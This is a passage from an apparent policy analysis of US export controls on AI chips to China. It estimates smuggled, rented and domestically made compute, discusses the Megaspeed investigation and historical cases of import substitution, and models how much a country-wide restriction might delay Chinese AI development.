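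ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* counts rented compute as part of China's supply and arrives at 2.8 million H100-equivalents in all, with a 90% range from 1.8 to 4.8 million. Taking away the 1.2 million that China bought legally or made, and Epoch AI's 660,000 smuggled, leaves about 900,000 rented. Grunewald gives a lower figure indirectly, by estimating that smuggled and rented chips together make up almost half of China's AI compute. If "almost half" means 47%, the total would be about 2.3 million and the rented part about 400,000. (This mixes estimates by different people from different months, so the range of 400,000 to 900,000 is a guide to the order of magnitude and no more.)

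Chinese firms may also be renting chips inside the United States, but there are hardly any data on this. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, calculates that renting even a modest share of American cloud capacity could be raising China's compute by more than 60%. China is on course to own less than 5% as much compute as the United States in 2026, so a 60% increase would require only about 3% of the American total.

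There is an argument for leaving rental unrestricted. Patel and colleagues point out that when Chinese developers rent chips outside China, American firms earn the profits, and US officials can monitor the developers and cut off their access almost immediately. Rental also gives the developers slightly less reason to use Chinese chips. These are good reasons to prefer rental to smuggling, which has none of these benefits. They are weaker reasons to allow unlimited rental, because developers keep any models they trained before losing access, and because US officials have not yet shown that they can monitor rental as closely as the argument assumes.

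### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed, founded in 2023 and registered in Singapore, kept its servers in South-East Asian data centres. By November 2025 it had reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips worth at least $4.6 billion, more than three times the number of H200s that mainland China has received under licence. It rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies, which was generally legal as long as Megaspeed was not Chinese.

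Grunewald doubts that Megaspeed was meaningfully independent. Alibaba reportedly lent it money and took its Malaysian business as collateral. New York Times reporters who visited its Singapore office in 2025 found two employees. In the newspaper's *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*, a former US official said that Megaspeed's ownership claims and possible links to sanctioned firms should have made Nvidia question the sales.

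The US Commerce Department opened an investigation of Megaspeed in 2024, according to the *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026). Singapore's police and customs officers started their own in February 2025. That June, Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, American agents inspected it, and Singapore's police interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang, and took her passport. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026) found no reports of charges against Megaspeed or Nvidia as of 11 November.

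The case became famous that month, and the publicity has made it harder to tell what is known.

| Claim | Who makes it | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|
| Some of Megaspeed's chips went to China | US officials suspect it, according to press reports | Megaspeed denies it; criminal investigation open |
| About 50,000 chips were missing | An Nvidia audit in late 2025, which found 86,000 of 136,000 | Nvidia later said that visits to more warehouses had located "substantially" all of them |
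| Alice Huang helped arrange shipments of 240,000 banned chips to China | Two people who know her, quoted by The Information | Unproven, and may overlap with Megaspeed's purchases |
| Alice Huang made false declarations about servers | Singapore's police investigated | Insufficient evidence; a warning for knowingly playing down her role in the company |
| Alice Huang spied for China | US and other officials suspect it, according to press reports | Reuters could not verify it; Beijing denies it |

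The missing chips matter most for the forecast. Nvidia has not published how many chips it found in the extra warehouses. It told officials it had visited eight data centre operators, but two of them said they didn't have Megaspeed's servers. Megaspeed has since announced its own audit, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*.

### Prosecutions in 2025 and 2026

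By mid-November 2026 the Justice Department under President Trump had charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations. In the largest, it charged Supermicro's co-founder in March 2026. Prosecutors allege that the defendants diverted $2.5 billion of servers through a front company, though in the indictment they allege that only $510 million of these went to China. Grunewald, citing press reports, identifies the buyer as OBON, a Bangkok firm. OBON's servers would have needed over 100 megawatts, compared with a few hundred for all of Thailand's data centres.

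Few of the other allegations have led to an admission. In one American case, Hao Global, a plea agreement indicates that 1,776 H100s reached China. Singapore had charged four people and four companies by July 2026, mostly with fraud, and on 13 November it brought 41 charges over 917 servers against a fifth person, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026). One of the accused runs Aperia, an early official Nvidia partner in the region, and has pleaded not guilty.

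Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls, so it charged the accused with fraud, alleging that they lied to suppliers about where the servers were going. In *Singapore's Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026), Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs also complains that Supermicro gave its police limited cooperation, and that American officials gave little help despite repeated requests since July 2025. The police needed records from the countries where the servers started and ended up, because they could not prove a false declaration from Singaporean paperwork alone. The lack of American help is awkward because the United States now threatens countries that tolerate evasion.

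### Listing firms or listing countries

In most of these cases, a little-known company ordered and received far more chips than its business would plausibly need. BIS can put such a company on the Entity List, but its owners can register another within days. Iran replaces its front companies in much the same way. The main argument for designating a whole country is that smugglers cannot replace a country such as Malaysia this way.

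A country's totals are also easier to check than a firm's. An inspector at one Bangkok company sees only an invoice and a warehouse, but someone who compares all the servers entering Thailand with the power its data centres can draw may notice a mismatch, even if the orders are split among many companies.

Country-wide restrictions also burden people who aren't smuggling, and smugglers can move to other countries. The record suggests they do. Russia's imports shifted to Armenia and Kyrgyzstan after 2022, and South-East Asia became a centre for Chinese demand after the United States closed the direct route to China. SemiAnalysis saw similar data centre growth in the Middle East, India and Brazil in early 2025. The November 2026 rule covers Brazil and much of the Gulf but does not name India. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026)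 lets the Commerce Secretary add any other country after consulting one colleague, which should shorten the time a new route stays open.

Smuggling will probably move to the next country much sooner than rental. A smuggler needs only a plausible buyer and a forwarding company there, while a cloud company needs buildings and electricity, which take a year or more to arrange in a country that has not planned for them.

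### The first weeks after 19 November

Suppliers overreacted, much as banks do. The rule required a licence for sales to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia but did not forbid them. Within a week Nvidia had told Dell, Supermicro and other manufacturers to stop shipping servers with its chips to those countries, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia halts shipments of AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries* (2026), which relays a Financial Times report. It was unclear whether the halt was temporary.

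The effects spread to companies with no Chinese business. Banks suspended loans for data centre projects, and one executive complained about the lack of guidance on how to apply for a licence (AIAIAI.FYI, *Nvidia pauses server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries*, 2026). SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule (AIAIAI.FYI, *SemiAnalysis*, 2026). Operators with Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their Nvidia chips.

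That last report is a little worrying. Chips in a Malaysian data centre with a Chinese tenant are at least in a known place. If the operator sells them in a hurry, the sale needs a licence, but it also puts thousands of second-hand chips on the market just when Chinese buyers have lost the ones they were renting.

Nobody has yet published evidence that trade has moved to a sixth country. Sixteen days is too short for it to show up, and the customs figures for December will not appear until 2027. The average price of the servers China imports from each country would be a good early sign, since a sudden rise to $400,000 for a new country would be hard to explain without diversion.

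Rental may move to the United States instead. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) warned in May that restricting only foreign data centres would encourage Chinese firms to rent from American ones, and argued for restricting both at once. The November rule seems not to cover chips that stay in the United States, and Nanos and colleagues note that Chinese companies may even build their own data centres there and use them from abroad. The bill Carnegie was discussing would deal with this, if Congress passed it, by letting BIS regulate cloud companies directly.

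### Inspectors and location checks

In 2025 BIS had roughly 600 staff to cover all the products it controls, and a single export control officer for South-East Asia and Australasia. In recent years it has done more than a thousand end-use checks a year worldwide, on everything from aircraft parts to machine tools. Megaspeed alone had 136,000 chips, or 17,000 servers of the usual size. Although Nvidia knew what it had sold, it missed more than a third of those chips in its first count.

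The rewards are also large compared with the risk of losing a shipment. Epoch AI lists one dealer who sold chips for $103 million that were worth $50 million at the manufacturer's price. At that margin, a smuggler profits if fewer than half the shipments fail. Prison is a better deterrent, but six more people whom Singapore's police want to question about Megaspeed have been outside Singapore since the investigation began.

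C4ADS, a Washington group that investigates illicit trade, recommends in its *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) checking middlemen more strictly, having chipmakers verify that their products reach authorised buyers, and working more closely with South-East Asian governments. Malaysia says it has tightened its oversight of AI chip exports, so there is already some basis for that cooperation.

Location checks would let chipmakers do much of the verification without visiting anyone. A server at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip signs a reply with a secret key that identifies it. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the time taken sets an upper limit on the distance:

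distance ≤ 100 km × (round trip in milliseconds)

If a chip supposedly in southern Malaysia replies to a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds, it is within 500 kilometres of the server. A reply from Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 26 milliseconds. Network delays can make a chip look further away than it is but never closer, so an honest owner with a bad connection may fail the test and have to repeat it.

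The check works only if the chip responds, so somebody has to follow up on chips that don't. A smuggler who extracted a chip's secret key could fake its response from anywhere. Chips already in China would need an update that their owners have no reason to install. The check also does nothing about rental, because a rented chip stays in its permitted location.

### How much a country-wide rule would remove

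This rough forecast for the first year uses the estimates above. It assumes that smuggling would have continued at its 2025 rate of 480,000 H100-equivalents a year and that Chinese firms rent between 400,000 and 900,000. The share that would still reach China by other routes is unknown, so the table uses three possible values.

| Share that finds another way | Smuggled compute lost | Rented compute lost | Loss as a share of China's compute at the end of 2025 |
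|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 360,000 | 300,000–675,000 | 29–38% |
| Half | 240,000 | 200,000–450,000 | 19–25% |
| Three quarters | 120,000 | 100,000–225,000 | 10–13% |

The middle row seems the most plausible if Washington enforces the rule seriously. Russia's purchases of battlefield goods may also have settled at about half their earlier volume, though the comparison is very loose. If SemiAnalysis is right about 2026, the actual amounts and China's total would both be larger than in the table. The loss of rented compute would come quickly, around the licence deadline in February 2027, while the loss of smuggled compute would build up over the year. The rule would not affect chips that smugglers have already delivered.

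Chinese firms' use of American data centres could change every result in the table. On the same figures, King's extra 60% would be about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, more than the largest loss shown. Some Chinese firms may already be renting there, in which case the rental estimates are too low. If they are not, they could in principle replace all the compute the rule took away by starting to do so, and no rule yet requires American cloud companies to check for this.

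## Forecasting how fast the target can build its own compute

Chinese developers who lose smuggled or rented Nvidia chips can buy Chinese ones instead, mostly from Huawei. A common objection to compute restrictions is that this extra business will build up the very industry that Washington wants to hold back. Spelled out, the argument has five steps:

1. The restriction cuts the supply of foreign chips, so local buyers order more local ones and pay more for them.
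2. The extra money lets local makers expand and do more research.
3. They can buy the machines, materials and parts that they need to expand.
4. They learn by producing, so their chips get better and cheaper.
5. Their chips become good enough, soon enough, that losing foreign supply no longer hurts much.

People who make the argument usually leave out the step about machines and parts because nobody would doubt it in most industries, but for AI chips it is the most doubtful of the five steps. The argument also needs a comparison with what would have happened without restrictions, since China might have built the same industry anyway.

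### French cotton under Napoleon's blockade

The best historical support for the argument comes from France. In 1806 Napoleon closed the ports of continental Europe to British goods. He meant to ruin British exporters, but he also shielded French cotton spinners from British machine-spun yarn, which cost at most half as much in London as French yarn did in Paris.

Juhász (2015), in *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption*, took advantage of the fact that the blockade leaked more in some places than in others. British merchants could smuggle goods through Gibraltar and Malta much more easily than across the North Sea. Yarn bound for northern France therefore had to take a long detour, while yarn bound for the south travelled much as before. Juhász worked out the routes from a shipping newspaper's records of sailings and calculated the distance from London to each French department, or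 administrative district. The average rose from the equivalent of 379 kilometres overland to 1,055. The main equation uses data from 1803 and 1812:

spindles per 1,000 people = department's usual level + nationwide change + γ × ln(distance to London) + error

Spindles are the parts of a spinning machine that take up the thread, so their number measures capacity. Juhász estimated γ at 33, which means that a department three-quarters of the way up the ranking of increases in distance gained more spindles than one a quarter of the way up, by about the average department's capacity in 1812. Across the French Empire, the number of spindles rose from 380,000 to about 1.4 million. France traded less wool and leather with Britain, and those industries show no such pattern, so the war in general probably wasn't the cause.

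The industry also outlived the blockade. For each extra spindle that a department had in 1812 because of the blockade, it had two or three more in 1840 and five or six more in 1887. These long-run estimates are less certain, because the change in distance predicts a department's capacity in 1812 only moderately well. France kept tariffs on British cotton after the war, so growth at home doesn't prove that its spinners could compete. But France went from a net importer to a net exporter of cotton goods, which made up 7.5% of its exports by 1828. Juhász (2018), the published version, adds that the better-protected regions had higher industrial output per person until the second half of the nineteenth century, but not later.

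Until 1843 Britain banned the export of spinning machines and the emigration of skilled workers, much like today's controls on chipmaking tools. The ban slowed the French but didn't stop them. Even before the Revolution the French crown was paying at least 100 foreign machine builders, and one mill owner in Toulouse recruited 12 engineers from Britain. The machines were also simple. An early one cost about seven weeks of a spinner's wages, and French spinners still worked most of their machines by hand during the wars. In the first years of disruption, nearly all the growth came from new firms, which could enter because they needed so little capital.

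### British mills without American cotton

British mills had the opposite problem in 1861, when they lost a raw material. The United States had supplied 77% of their cotton in 1860 and India 17%. The Union navy blockaded the South during the Civil War, and British output fell by as much as half. The mills could buy more Indian cotton, but it arrived dirty and had small seeds that the existing machines did not remove well.

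*Necessity is the Mother of Invention* (Hanlon 2014) compares British patents for the three types of machine that dealt with these problems to patents for 19 other types of spinning machinery. During the war, patents for the three types roughly tripled relative to the rest. The estimate is 1.13 in natural logs, or a factor of about 3.1, and its margin of error is wide because it rests on only three types of machine. Inventors responded within a year of the war's start. Dobson & Barlow, a large machine maker that had apparently never made a cotton gin before, went through four gin designs in about four years.

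The new machines seem to have worked. By Hanlon's rough calculation, mills wasted about 22% of their Indian cotton in 1862 and 16–18% by 1866–68. The price of Indian cotton relative to American fell early in the war and then recovered even though India was supplying far more, which suggests the machines had increased mills' demand for it.

The new machines came quickly because Britain already had one of the world's best textile-machine industries. Even so, the mills lost a great deal of output while inventors were developing them. The machines also did not end Britain's dependence on American cotton. By the late 1870s, India's share of British cotton imports was back to its pre-war level.

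### Rare earths after 2010

Rare earths are metals that manufacturers use in small amounts in magnets, catalysts and batteries. China mined 98% of the world's supply in 2009. In 2010 it cut its export quota for the second half of the year by 72%, and prices rose by a factor of 10 to 45, depending on the metal. Prices stayed high for about five years, until China dropped the quotas after losing a case at the World Trade Organization.

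Alfaro, Fadinger and colleagues (2025), in *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains*, scored each manufacturing industry by how much rare earth it used and how hard the metals were to replace. They then compared industries in the 50 largest economies before and after 2010. Outside China, an industry one standard deviation more exposed than average took out 7.4% more patents for using less rare earth or replacing it, and its exports grew 0.35 percentage points a year faster. Inside China, neither these patents nor export growth rose significantly. The effect on exports was clear in Japan, weaker in Europe, and too small to distinguish from zero in the United States.

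Because these estimates compare industries with one another, they don't show that users of rare earths were better off than if China had kept exporting. To test that, Alfaro and colleagues built a model of world trade. In the model, the restriction costs other countries a good deal of income if firms can't change their technology, but almost all of that loss disappears if they can.

New supply helped much less. Australian mining grew somewhat, a processing plant opened in Malaysia in 2013, and the main American mine went bankrupt soon after reopening and did not restart until 2018. China still refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, and it restricted exports again in April 2025. Firms had learned to use less, but they still had to buy what they needed from China.

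### What made substitution work

| | What ran short | How users adapted | New supply of the missing good | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French spinning, 1803–13 | British yarn | Bought French yarn | Large, from new French mills | France kept the industry |
| British mills, 1861–65 | American cotton | Improved machines for Indian cotton | None at home | Mills returned to American cotton |
| Rare earths, 2010–15 | Chinese exports | Used less, or redesigned products | Slow and small | Dependence on China continued |

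France was the only case in which local producers replaced the missing good, and they could get everything they needed, including the machines, people who knew how to build them, and raw cotton. In the other two cases users mostly coped by inventing. Hanlon uses the same theory as Alfaro and colleagues to explain which way the inventors went. If users can easily switch to something similar, they spend more on the alternative and inventors improve it. If they can't, they spend more on the scarce good even while buying less of it, and inventors look for ways to use less. The ease of switching between foreign and home suppliers, η, therefore affects what Chinese engineers will work on, in addition to largely determining leverage over China.

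Investors also have to believe the shortage will last. A rare-earth mine takes years to open, and its owners can lose their whole investment if China resumes exports in the meantime. French mill owners had tariffs to protect them after the war.

China's chipmakers meet most of these conditions. They have plenty of engineers, an existing industry, state money, and a government that will probably guarantee them customers even if Washington lifts its restrictions. They have more trouble getting machines and parts, and lately memory has been the hardest to get.

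### Huawei's output in 2026

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. The 2026 chips are equal to about 880,000 H100s. Nvidia will make 5.9 million chips, equal to 23 million H100s, so Huawei's chips will have less than 4% of the total computing power of Nvidia's. Huawei will make about a quarter as many chips, and each will have about a seventh of the computing power.

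Huawei's chips differ mainly in their memory. The compute figures below follow from Epoch AI's totals, with each Ascend 950 counted as half an H100.

| Chip | Number | Where the memory comes from | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Ordinary low-power memory, probably Chinese | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Korean HBM, stockpiled by the end of 2024 or smuggled in 2025 | 340,000 |
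| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 40,000 |

Chips with foreign memory provide more than two-fifths of the compute, and chips with Chinese HBM only about a seventh. Chinese firms stockpiled about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM before American controls took effect at the end of 2024. That stockpile should run out this year. The figures for smuggled memory are speculative, since Epoch AI inferred them from unusual jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors.

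Some of the processors were foreign too. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), a SemiAnalysis report, says that Huawei got more than 2.9 million processor dies from TSMC in breach of export controls. A die is a single piece of silicon, and the 910C contains two. The report forecast that this stock would run out by the middle of 2026.

Patel and colleagues also predicted that without more foreign HBM, Huawei could not make even a million chips in 2026. It is making more than that partly because it designed the 950PR around slower memory that Chinese factories already produce in quantity. Slow memory hurts performance less when a model reads a user's question than when it writes the answer, so Huawei sells the 950PR for reading and saves its scarce HBM for writing. British inventors did much the same with Indian cotton. The design gives up a lot of performance,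 since the 950PR has half the memory bandwidth of the older 910C.

Official and private forecasts have tended to underestimate Huawei's output. In June 2025 the US Commerce Department expected China to make 200,000 AI chips that year, a quarter of what Huawei alone is now thought to have made. In December 2025 McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, used 400,000 as a median estimate for the year and called 800,000 very aggressive. But McGuire's main conclusion, that Huawei would make no more than about 5% as much compute as Nvidia, has held up. Huawei made more chips than expected, but its new ones are individually weaker than the 910C, and Nvidia grew too.

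The error matters more when China's output is compared with its imports. By Epoch AI's figures, the million H200s that the January 2026 rule might let in would only slightly exceed Huawei's output. The Institute for Progress had expected them to be four times what China could make.

### The forecast to 2030

Once the foreign stockpile is gone, Huawei's output will depend on how much HBM Chinese firms can make or smuggle. The main Chinese maker, CXMT, was putting only 5,000 wafers a month into HBM at the end of 2025. (A wafer is the disc of silicon from which chips are cut.) SemiAnalysis expects that to reach 30,000 a month by the end of 2026 and 100,000 in 2028.

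Epoch AI estimates how far behind Nvidia Huawei would be if it used only Chinese HBM, and splits the gap into two parts:

gap in output = gap in usable HBM × gap in compute per gigabyte of HBM

2026: 73 × 2.7 ≈ 200
2028: 11 × 9 ≈ 100

Chinese memory makers would catch up a good deal over the two years, but Huawei would lose half of that gain because Nvidia's processors improve faster than its own. In 2028 Huawei would make about a million H100-equivalents, or 1% of Nvidia's output. Even if it smuggled in ten times as much HBM as it got from Chinese factories, at a cost of over $40 billion, its output would reach only 11% of Nvidia's.

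The gap is smaller in memory bandwidth, where Huawei would reach about 3% of Nvidia's output in 2028. Huawei's best chip this year has roughly the bandwidth of an H100. If it sells for $20,000, as Epoch AI assumes, it may match Nvidia's current B300 in bandwidth per dollar.

Huawei's processors are weaker because its manufacturer, SMIC, can't buy the most advanced lithography machines. Epoch AI expects SMIC to stay at roughly the 5-nanometre level until at least 2030, while TSMC packs about twice as many transistors into the same area. Huawei plans to compensate by putting more silicon in each package, which makes it depend on yield, the share of dies that work. Yield falls exponentially with the size of the die. Epoch AI gives the example of a phone chip of 137 square millimetres with a yield of 70%. At the same rate of defects,

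yield = 0.70^(area ÷ 137)

The formula gives a yield of 18% for the 910C's dies, which measure about 665 square millimetres. It gives 35% for the 950's dies, which measure about 400, and this is probably why Huawei shrank them. If SMIC learned to halve its defects, the yield on a 400-square-millimetre die would rise to 59%, and SMIC would get two-thirds more working chips from the same machines.

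Huawei intends to start stacking one layer of AI processor on top of another in 2030, and is trying the technique first on phone chips. Most of the machines for bonding the layers are not under export controls. Besi, a leading maker of one kind, got 45% of its sales from China in the last quarter of 2025, up from about 27% in the first half of the year. Nvidia expects to sell stacked processors two years before Huawei, with denser layers than Huawei's.

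The only estimate for 2030 is a rough calculation by Epoch AI, which assumes that China can process 2 million memory wafers a month by then, more than some analysts expect, and uses 30% of them for HBM. Under those assumptions, Huawei would make 12–18 million H100-equivalents that year, or 12–18% of what Nvidia is expected to make in 2028.

These percentages understate how much would change for China. An output of 12 million H100-equivalents in one year would be about five times all the compute Chinese firms had at the end of 2025, including smuggled and rented compute. Huawei could remain far behind Nvidia and still supply Chinese developers with a great deal of compute. But by then, a leading developer may need far more than it does today.

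### The optimistic estimates

Optimists about Chinese chips can point to SMIC's projected growth. Patel and colleagues put its capacity for 7-nanometre and more advanced chips at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, which they called conservative. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* reports a more ambitious goal of 100,000 within two years and 500,000 by 2030. Huawei is also adding its own factories, which could eventually produce more than SMIC's comparable lines.

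Most of this capacity would be useless for AI without high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Patel and colleagues calculated that Huawei could make more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026 if it had enough HBM for every processor SMIC could supply, but only about 300,000 with Chinese HBM alone. Five million 910Cs would be about 4 million H100-equivalents, or 17% of Nvidia's output this year. If smuggling, a technical advance or looser controls ended the HBM shortage, Huawei's output could rise several-fold within a year or two. Chinese negotiators seem to have recognized this, since in the 2025 trade talks they asked Washington to loosen its limits on HBM but did not ask for lithography machines or access to TSMC.

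Market shares, the figures optimists quote most often, are a poor guide to production capacity. If a country buys three foreign chips for every local one and then loses access to the foreign ones, its local makers' share rises from 25% to 100% even if they make no more chips. Nvidia had 66% of China's AI chip market in 2024, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in spring 2026 that the share had fallen to zero. Morgan Stanley, as cited in The Next Web's *US export controls are pushing China's AI chip industry away from GPUs*, expects Huawei to take 62% of the domestic market in 2026 and its rival Cambricon 14%. These figures also exclude smuggled chips.

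Sales and prices are better evidence that demand has moved to local makers. Huawei expects about $12 billion in AI chip revenue in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, and the price of the 950PR has reportedly risen by about 20%. The price rise also suggests that Huawei can't make enough chips to meet its orders. If so, more demand will mostly raise prices in the short run.

Extra demand for Chinese chips can improve their software at once, because writing software doesn't require HBM or lithography machines. DeepSeek, which had failed to train a model on Huawei's chips, released V4 in April 2026 after adapting it to run on them with Huawei's help. Each large customer that does this finds faults that Huawei can fix for the next one, and Nvidia's software improved in much the same way over two decades. Developers who have to use Chinese chips will probably make them more useful, even in years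 when Huawei can't increase production much.

### Whether the controls caused it

CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* makes the strongest case that the controls sped up China's shift to domestic chips and chipmaking tools. Beijing had long pressed Chinese firms to buy Chinese, but the firms preferred better foreign products. After 2022 they could no longer count on getting those, so they had their own reason to buy Chinese. Chinese toolmakers had 10–15% of their home market before the controls, 25% in 2024 and 35% in 2025, above the official target of 30%. Their share is now 40% for some kinds of tool. CSIS concludes that the controls may be achieving what decades of Chinese industrial policy could not.

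The timing supports this. Beijing began its push in 2014 and 2015 and has since put an estimated $150 billion of public money into chips, but Chinese toolmakers' share stayed low until 2021. If subsidies alone were enough, it should have risen sooner. American toolmakers also told CSIS in a 2025 study that Chinese customers were designing out their products. Many of these American companies were still selling more to China than before, but much less than they thought they would have sold otherwise.

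But the timing has other possible explanations. Juhász could compare northern France with southern France, whereas every Chinese chipmaker has faced the same American policy since 2022. The years before 2022 aren't a clean comparison either, because the United States had already blacklisted Huawei in 2019. Beijing also increased its own pressure after 2022, for example by telling telecoms companies to remove foreign chips from their networks by 2027. It may have done this because of the controls, or it might have done it anyway.

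Products that the controls did not cover offer a partial check on whether localisation is mainly a response to losing foreign supply. If it is, it should be much weaker for older, simpler chips, which anyone may still sell to Chinese firms. But Chinese firms have switched to local suppliers for these chips too, and China now has about half the world's capacity for making them. CSIS argues that buyers of simple chips are protecting themselves against controls that might come later. That is plausible, but then the controls may have affected these chips too, so they are not a clean comparison. Much of the toolmakers' gain has probably also come from older production lines, not from the ones that make AI chips.

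The largest difficulty is that Beijing has discouraged purchases of Nvidia's chips. In 2025, McGuire suspected that its coolness towards the H20 was a bargaining tactic to get something better, as did Patel and colleagues. Washington then approved the much more powerful H200. Beijing told companies to avoid American chips "unless absolutely necessary" and was reportedly planning to cap imports, and few H200s had reached the mainland by November. The simpler explanation is that Beijing is willing to give up some compute now so that Huawei has customers later, though it may still be holding out for a better offer.

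If that is right, a government forecasting the effect of a ban should assume that, without it, Chinese firms would have bought only as many Nvidia chips as Beijing allowed. A ban then takes away less compute than it seems to. It also adds less demand for Huawei's chips, because Beijing was already creating much of that demand by decree.

### Controls on chips and controls on tools

A ban on finished chips gives local chipmakers more customers, but a ban on chipmaking tools and HBM limits how many chips they can make for those customers.

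| | Tools and HBM on sale | Tools and HBM restricted |
|---|---|---|
| **Foreign chips on sale** | Local makers can expand but struggle to find buyers | Local makers have few buyers and little capacity, and the target relies on imports |
| **Foreign chips restricted** | Local makers have eager buyers and can expand to serve them | Buyers queue for local chips, and prices rise more than output |

The substitution argument is strongest in the bottom left cell. French spinners were roughly there because Britain's ban on exporting machines worked so badly. American policy has aimed for the bottom right cell since 2022, but it did not restrict HBM until December 2024. Washington announced the limits on 2 December and required full compliance by the 31st, and Chinese buyers used the delay to stock up. Samsung shipped about 7 million HBM stacks to China that month, more than half of the stockpile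 that supplied Huawei for the next two years.

Controls on chipmaking tools have leaked for similar reasons. Patel and colleagues note that Japan and the Netherlands often matched American rules about six months late, or never, so Chinese firms rushed to order years' worth of machines in the meantime. CXMT stockpiled heavily in 2024 and was still not on the Entity List in September 2025. Huawei spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking tools in 2024, up from almost none in 2022.

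A government that plans to restrict compute for a whole country should therefore restrict chipmaking tools and memory first, together with its allies and with little notice, and finished chips afterwards. If it restricts finished chips first, local chipmakers get the extra orders while they can still buy the equipment to fill them.

The interaction also weakens the argument that the United States should sell H200s to slow Huawei down. Huawei seems to sell every AI chip it can make, so a moderate number of H200s would add to China's compute without reducing Huawei's production much. McGuire calculated that 3 million H200s in one year would give China more computing power than its own factories could provide until 2028 or 2029. Sales on that scale might eventually cut into Huawei's orders, but China would already have the chips by then.

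Over a longer period a ban on chips could still backfire, because high prices draw investment into memory and into better processors. A rough calculation shows when. Suppose that a ban stops China from importing a million H100-equivalents a year, about the most that the January 2026 rule would let in. With the ban in place, suppose that Huawei makes 0.9 million in 2026, 0.9 million in 2027, 1 million in 2028, 4 million in 2029 and 15 million in 2030. (The figures for 2026 and 2028 are Epoch AI's estimates, and the one for 2030 is the middle of its optimistic range. The other two are guesses.) The ban leaves China with less compute overall unless it is responsible for at least this share of everything Huawei has made:

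| By the end of | Imports lost | Huawei's total output | Share that the ban must have caused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 3 million | 2.8 million | More than all of it |
| 2029 | 4 million | 6.8 million | 59% |
| 2030 | 5 million | 21.8 million | 23% |

On these numbers, the ban almost certainly leaves China with less compute until 2029, and after that it could leave it with more or less. Nobody has measured how much of Huawei's growth the controls have caused, and 23% is not implausible. The result depends heavily on HBM. If Huawei reached only 5 million H100-equivalents in 2030, and 2.2 million the year before, the ban would have to account for half of its output for China to break even. If tool and memory controls delay CXMT, they therefore also delay the point at which a chip ban might start to help China more than it hurts.

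The calculation leaves out two factors that have opposite effects. Nvidia's chips are improving quickly, so the chips China would have imported in 2030 might amount to far more than a million H100-equivalents. But Beijing might not have allowed imports of even a million.

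## Estimating how far lost compute delays AI development

To estimate how many months a government gains from a designation, one needs a forecast of how many chips the designation removes, a running tally of China's compute, a formula that converts missing compute into time, and some evidence that compute is what holds Chinese developers back. The tally is simple arithmetic, although several of the inputs are guesses. The evidence that compute is what holds developers back is mixed.

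### A running account of China's compute

For any year,

compute at year's end = compute a year earlier + legal imports + newly rented + smuggled + domestic output

This ignores old chips wearing out, which makes little difference over four years. For the starting level, ChinaTalk published two counts by different people, who didn't compare notes until both had finished. One added up chips and got 2.7 million H100-equivalents. The other added up the work that Chinese AI users needed done and got 2.8 million. (The second author concedes that both could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel.) Adding 2026 brings the total to about 4.5 million by the end of this year, as follows:

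- Bought legally or made in China: 2.3 million. Without a designation, legal imports add 0.5 million a year, which is half of what Washington might allow and far more than Beijing has accepted so far. Domestic output adds 1.1 million in 2027, 1.3 million in 2028, 5 million in 2029 and 19 million in 2030.
- Smuggled: 1.2 million, with another 0.5 million a year.
- Rented: 1 million, with another 1 million a year.

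The domestic figures are the previous section's Huawei forecasts, including the optimistic one for 2030, increased by 25% because Epoch AI estimates that Huawei accounts for about 80% of Chinese production. The growth in rentals is a guess.

Now suppose a designation starts in January 2027 and removes a share r of all foreign compute except the chips already in China. Existing rentals go at once, and new foreign compute, which would have come in at 2 million a year, shrinks by the same share. By the end of year n the designation has removed

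r × (1 + 2n) million H100-equivalents

With r at three quarters, that is 2.25 million after one year and 6.75 million after four.

### When substitution wins

The earlier break-even counted only lost legal imports. Once smuggled and rented compute are included, China ends up with more compute than it would otherwise have had only if

extra domestic output, summed over the years > r × (1 + 2n)

The table shows how much domestic output would have to rise, compared with no designation, for China to break even.

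| By the end of | Domestic output without a designation | Rise needed if three quarters is removed | Rise needed if one quarter is removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 1.1 million | 205% | 68% |
| 2028 | 2.4 million | 156% | 52% |
| 2029 | 7.4 million | 71% | 24% |
| 2030 | 26.4 million | 26% | 9% |

China cannot achieve the increases in output needed for 2027 and 2028 as long as memory limits what Huawei can make, but the increase needed by 2030 is feasible. These figures depend on foreign compute staying at 2 million a year. If it had grown by half each year, as better Nvidia chips came out, China would need to raise its output by 49% by 2030 instead of 26%.

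The last column is a concern because a publicized but weakly enforced designation is the version most likely to backfire. It removes little compute, so a small rise in domestic output cancels the loss. That rise may be nearly as large as under strict enforcement, because Beijing and Chinese buyers react to the announcement as well as to the missing chips. They may have reacted similarly in the case of simple chips that nobody had restricted.

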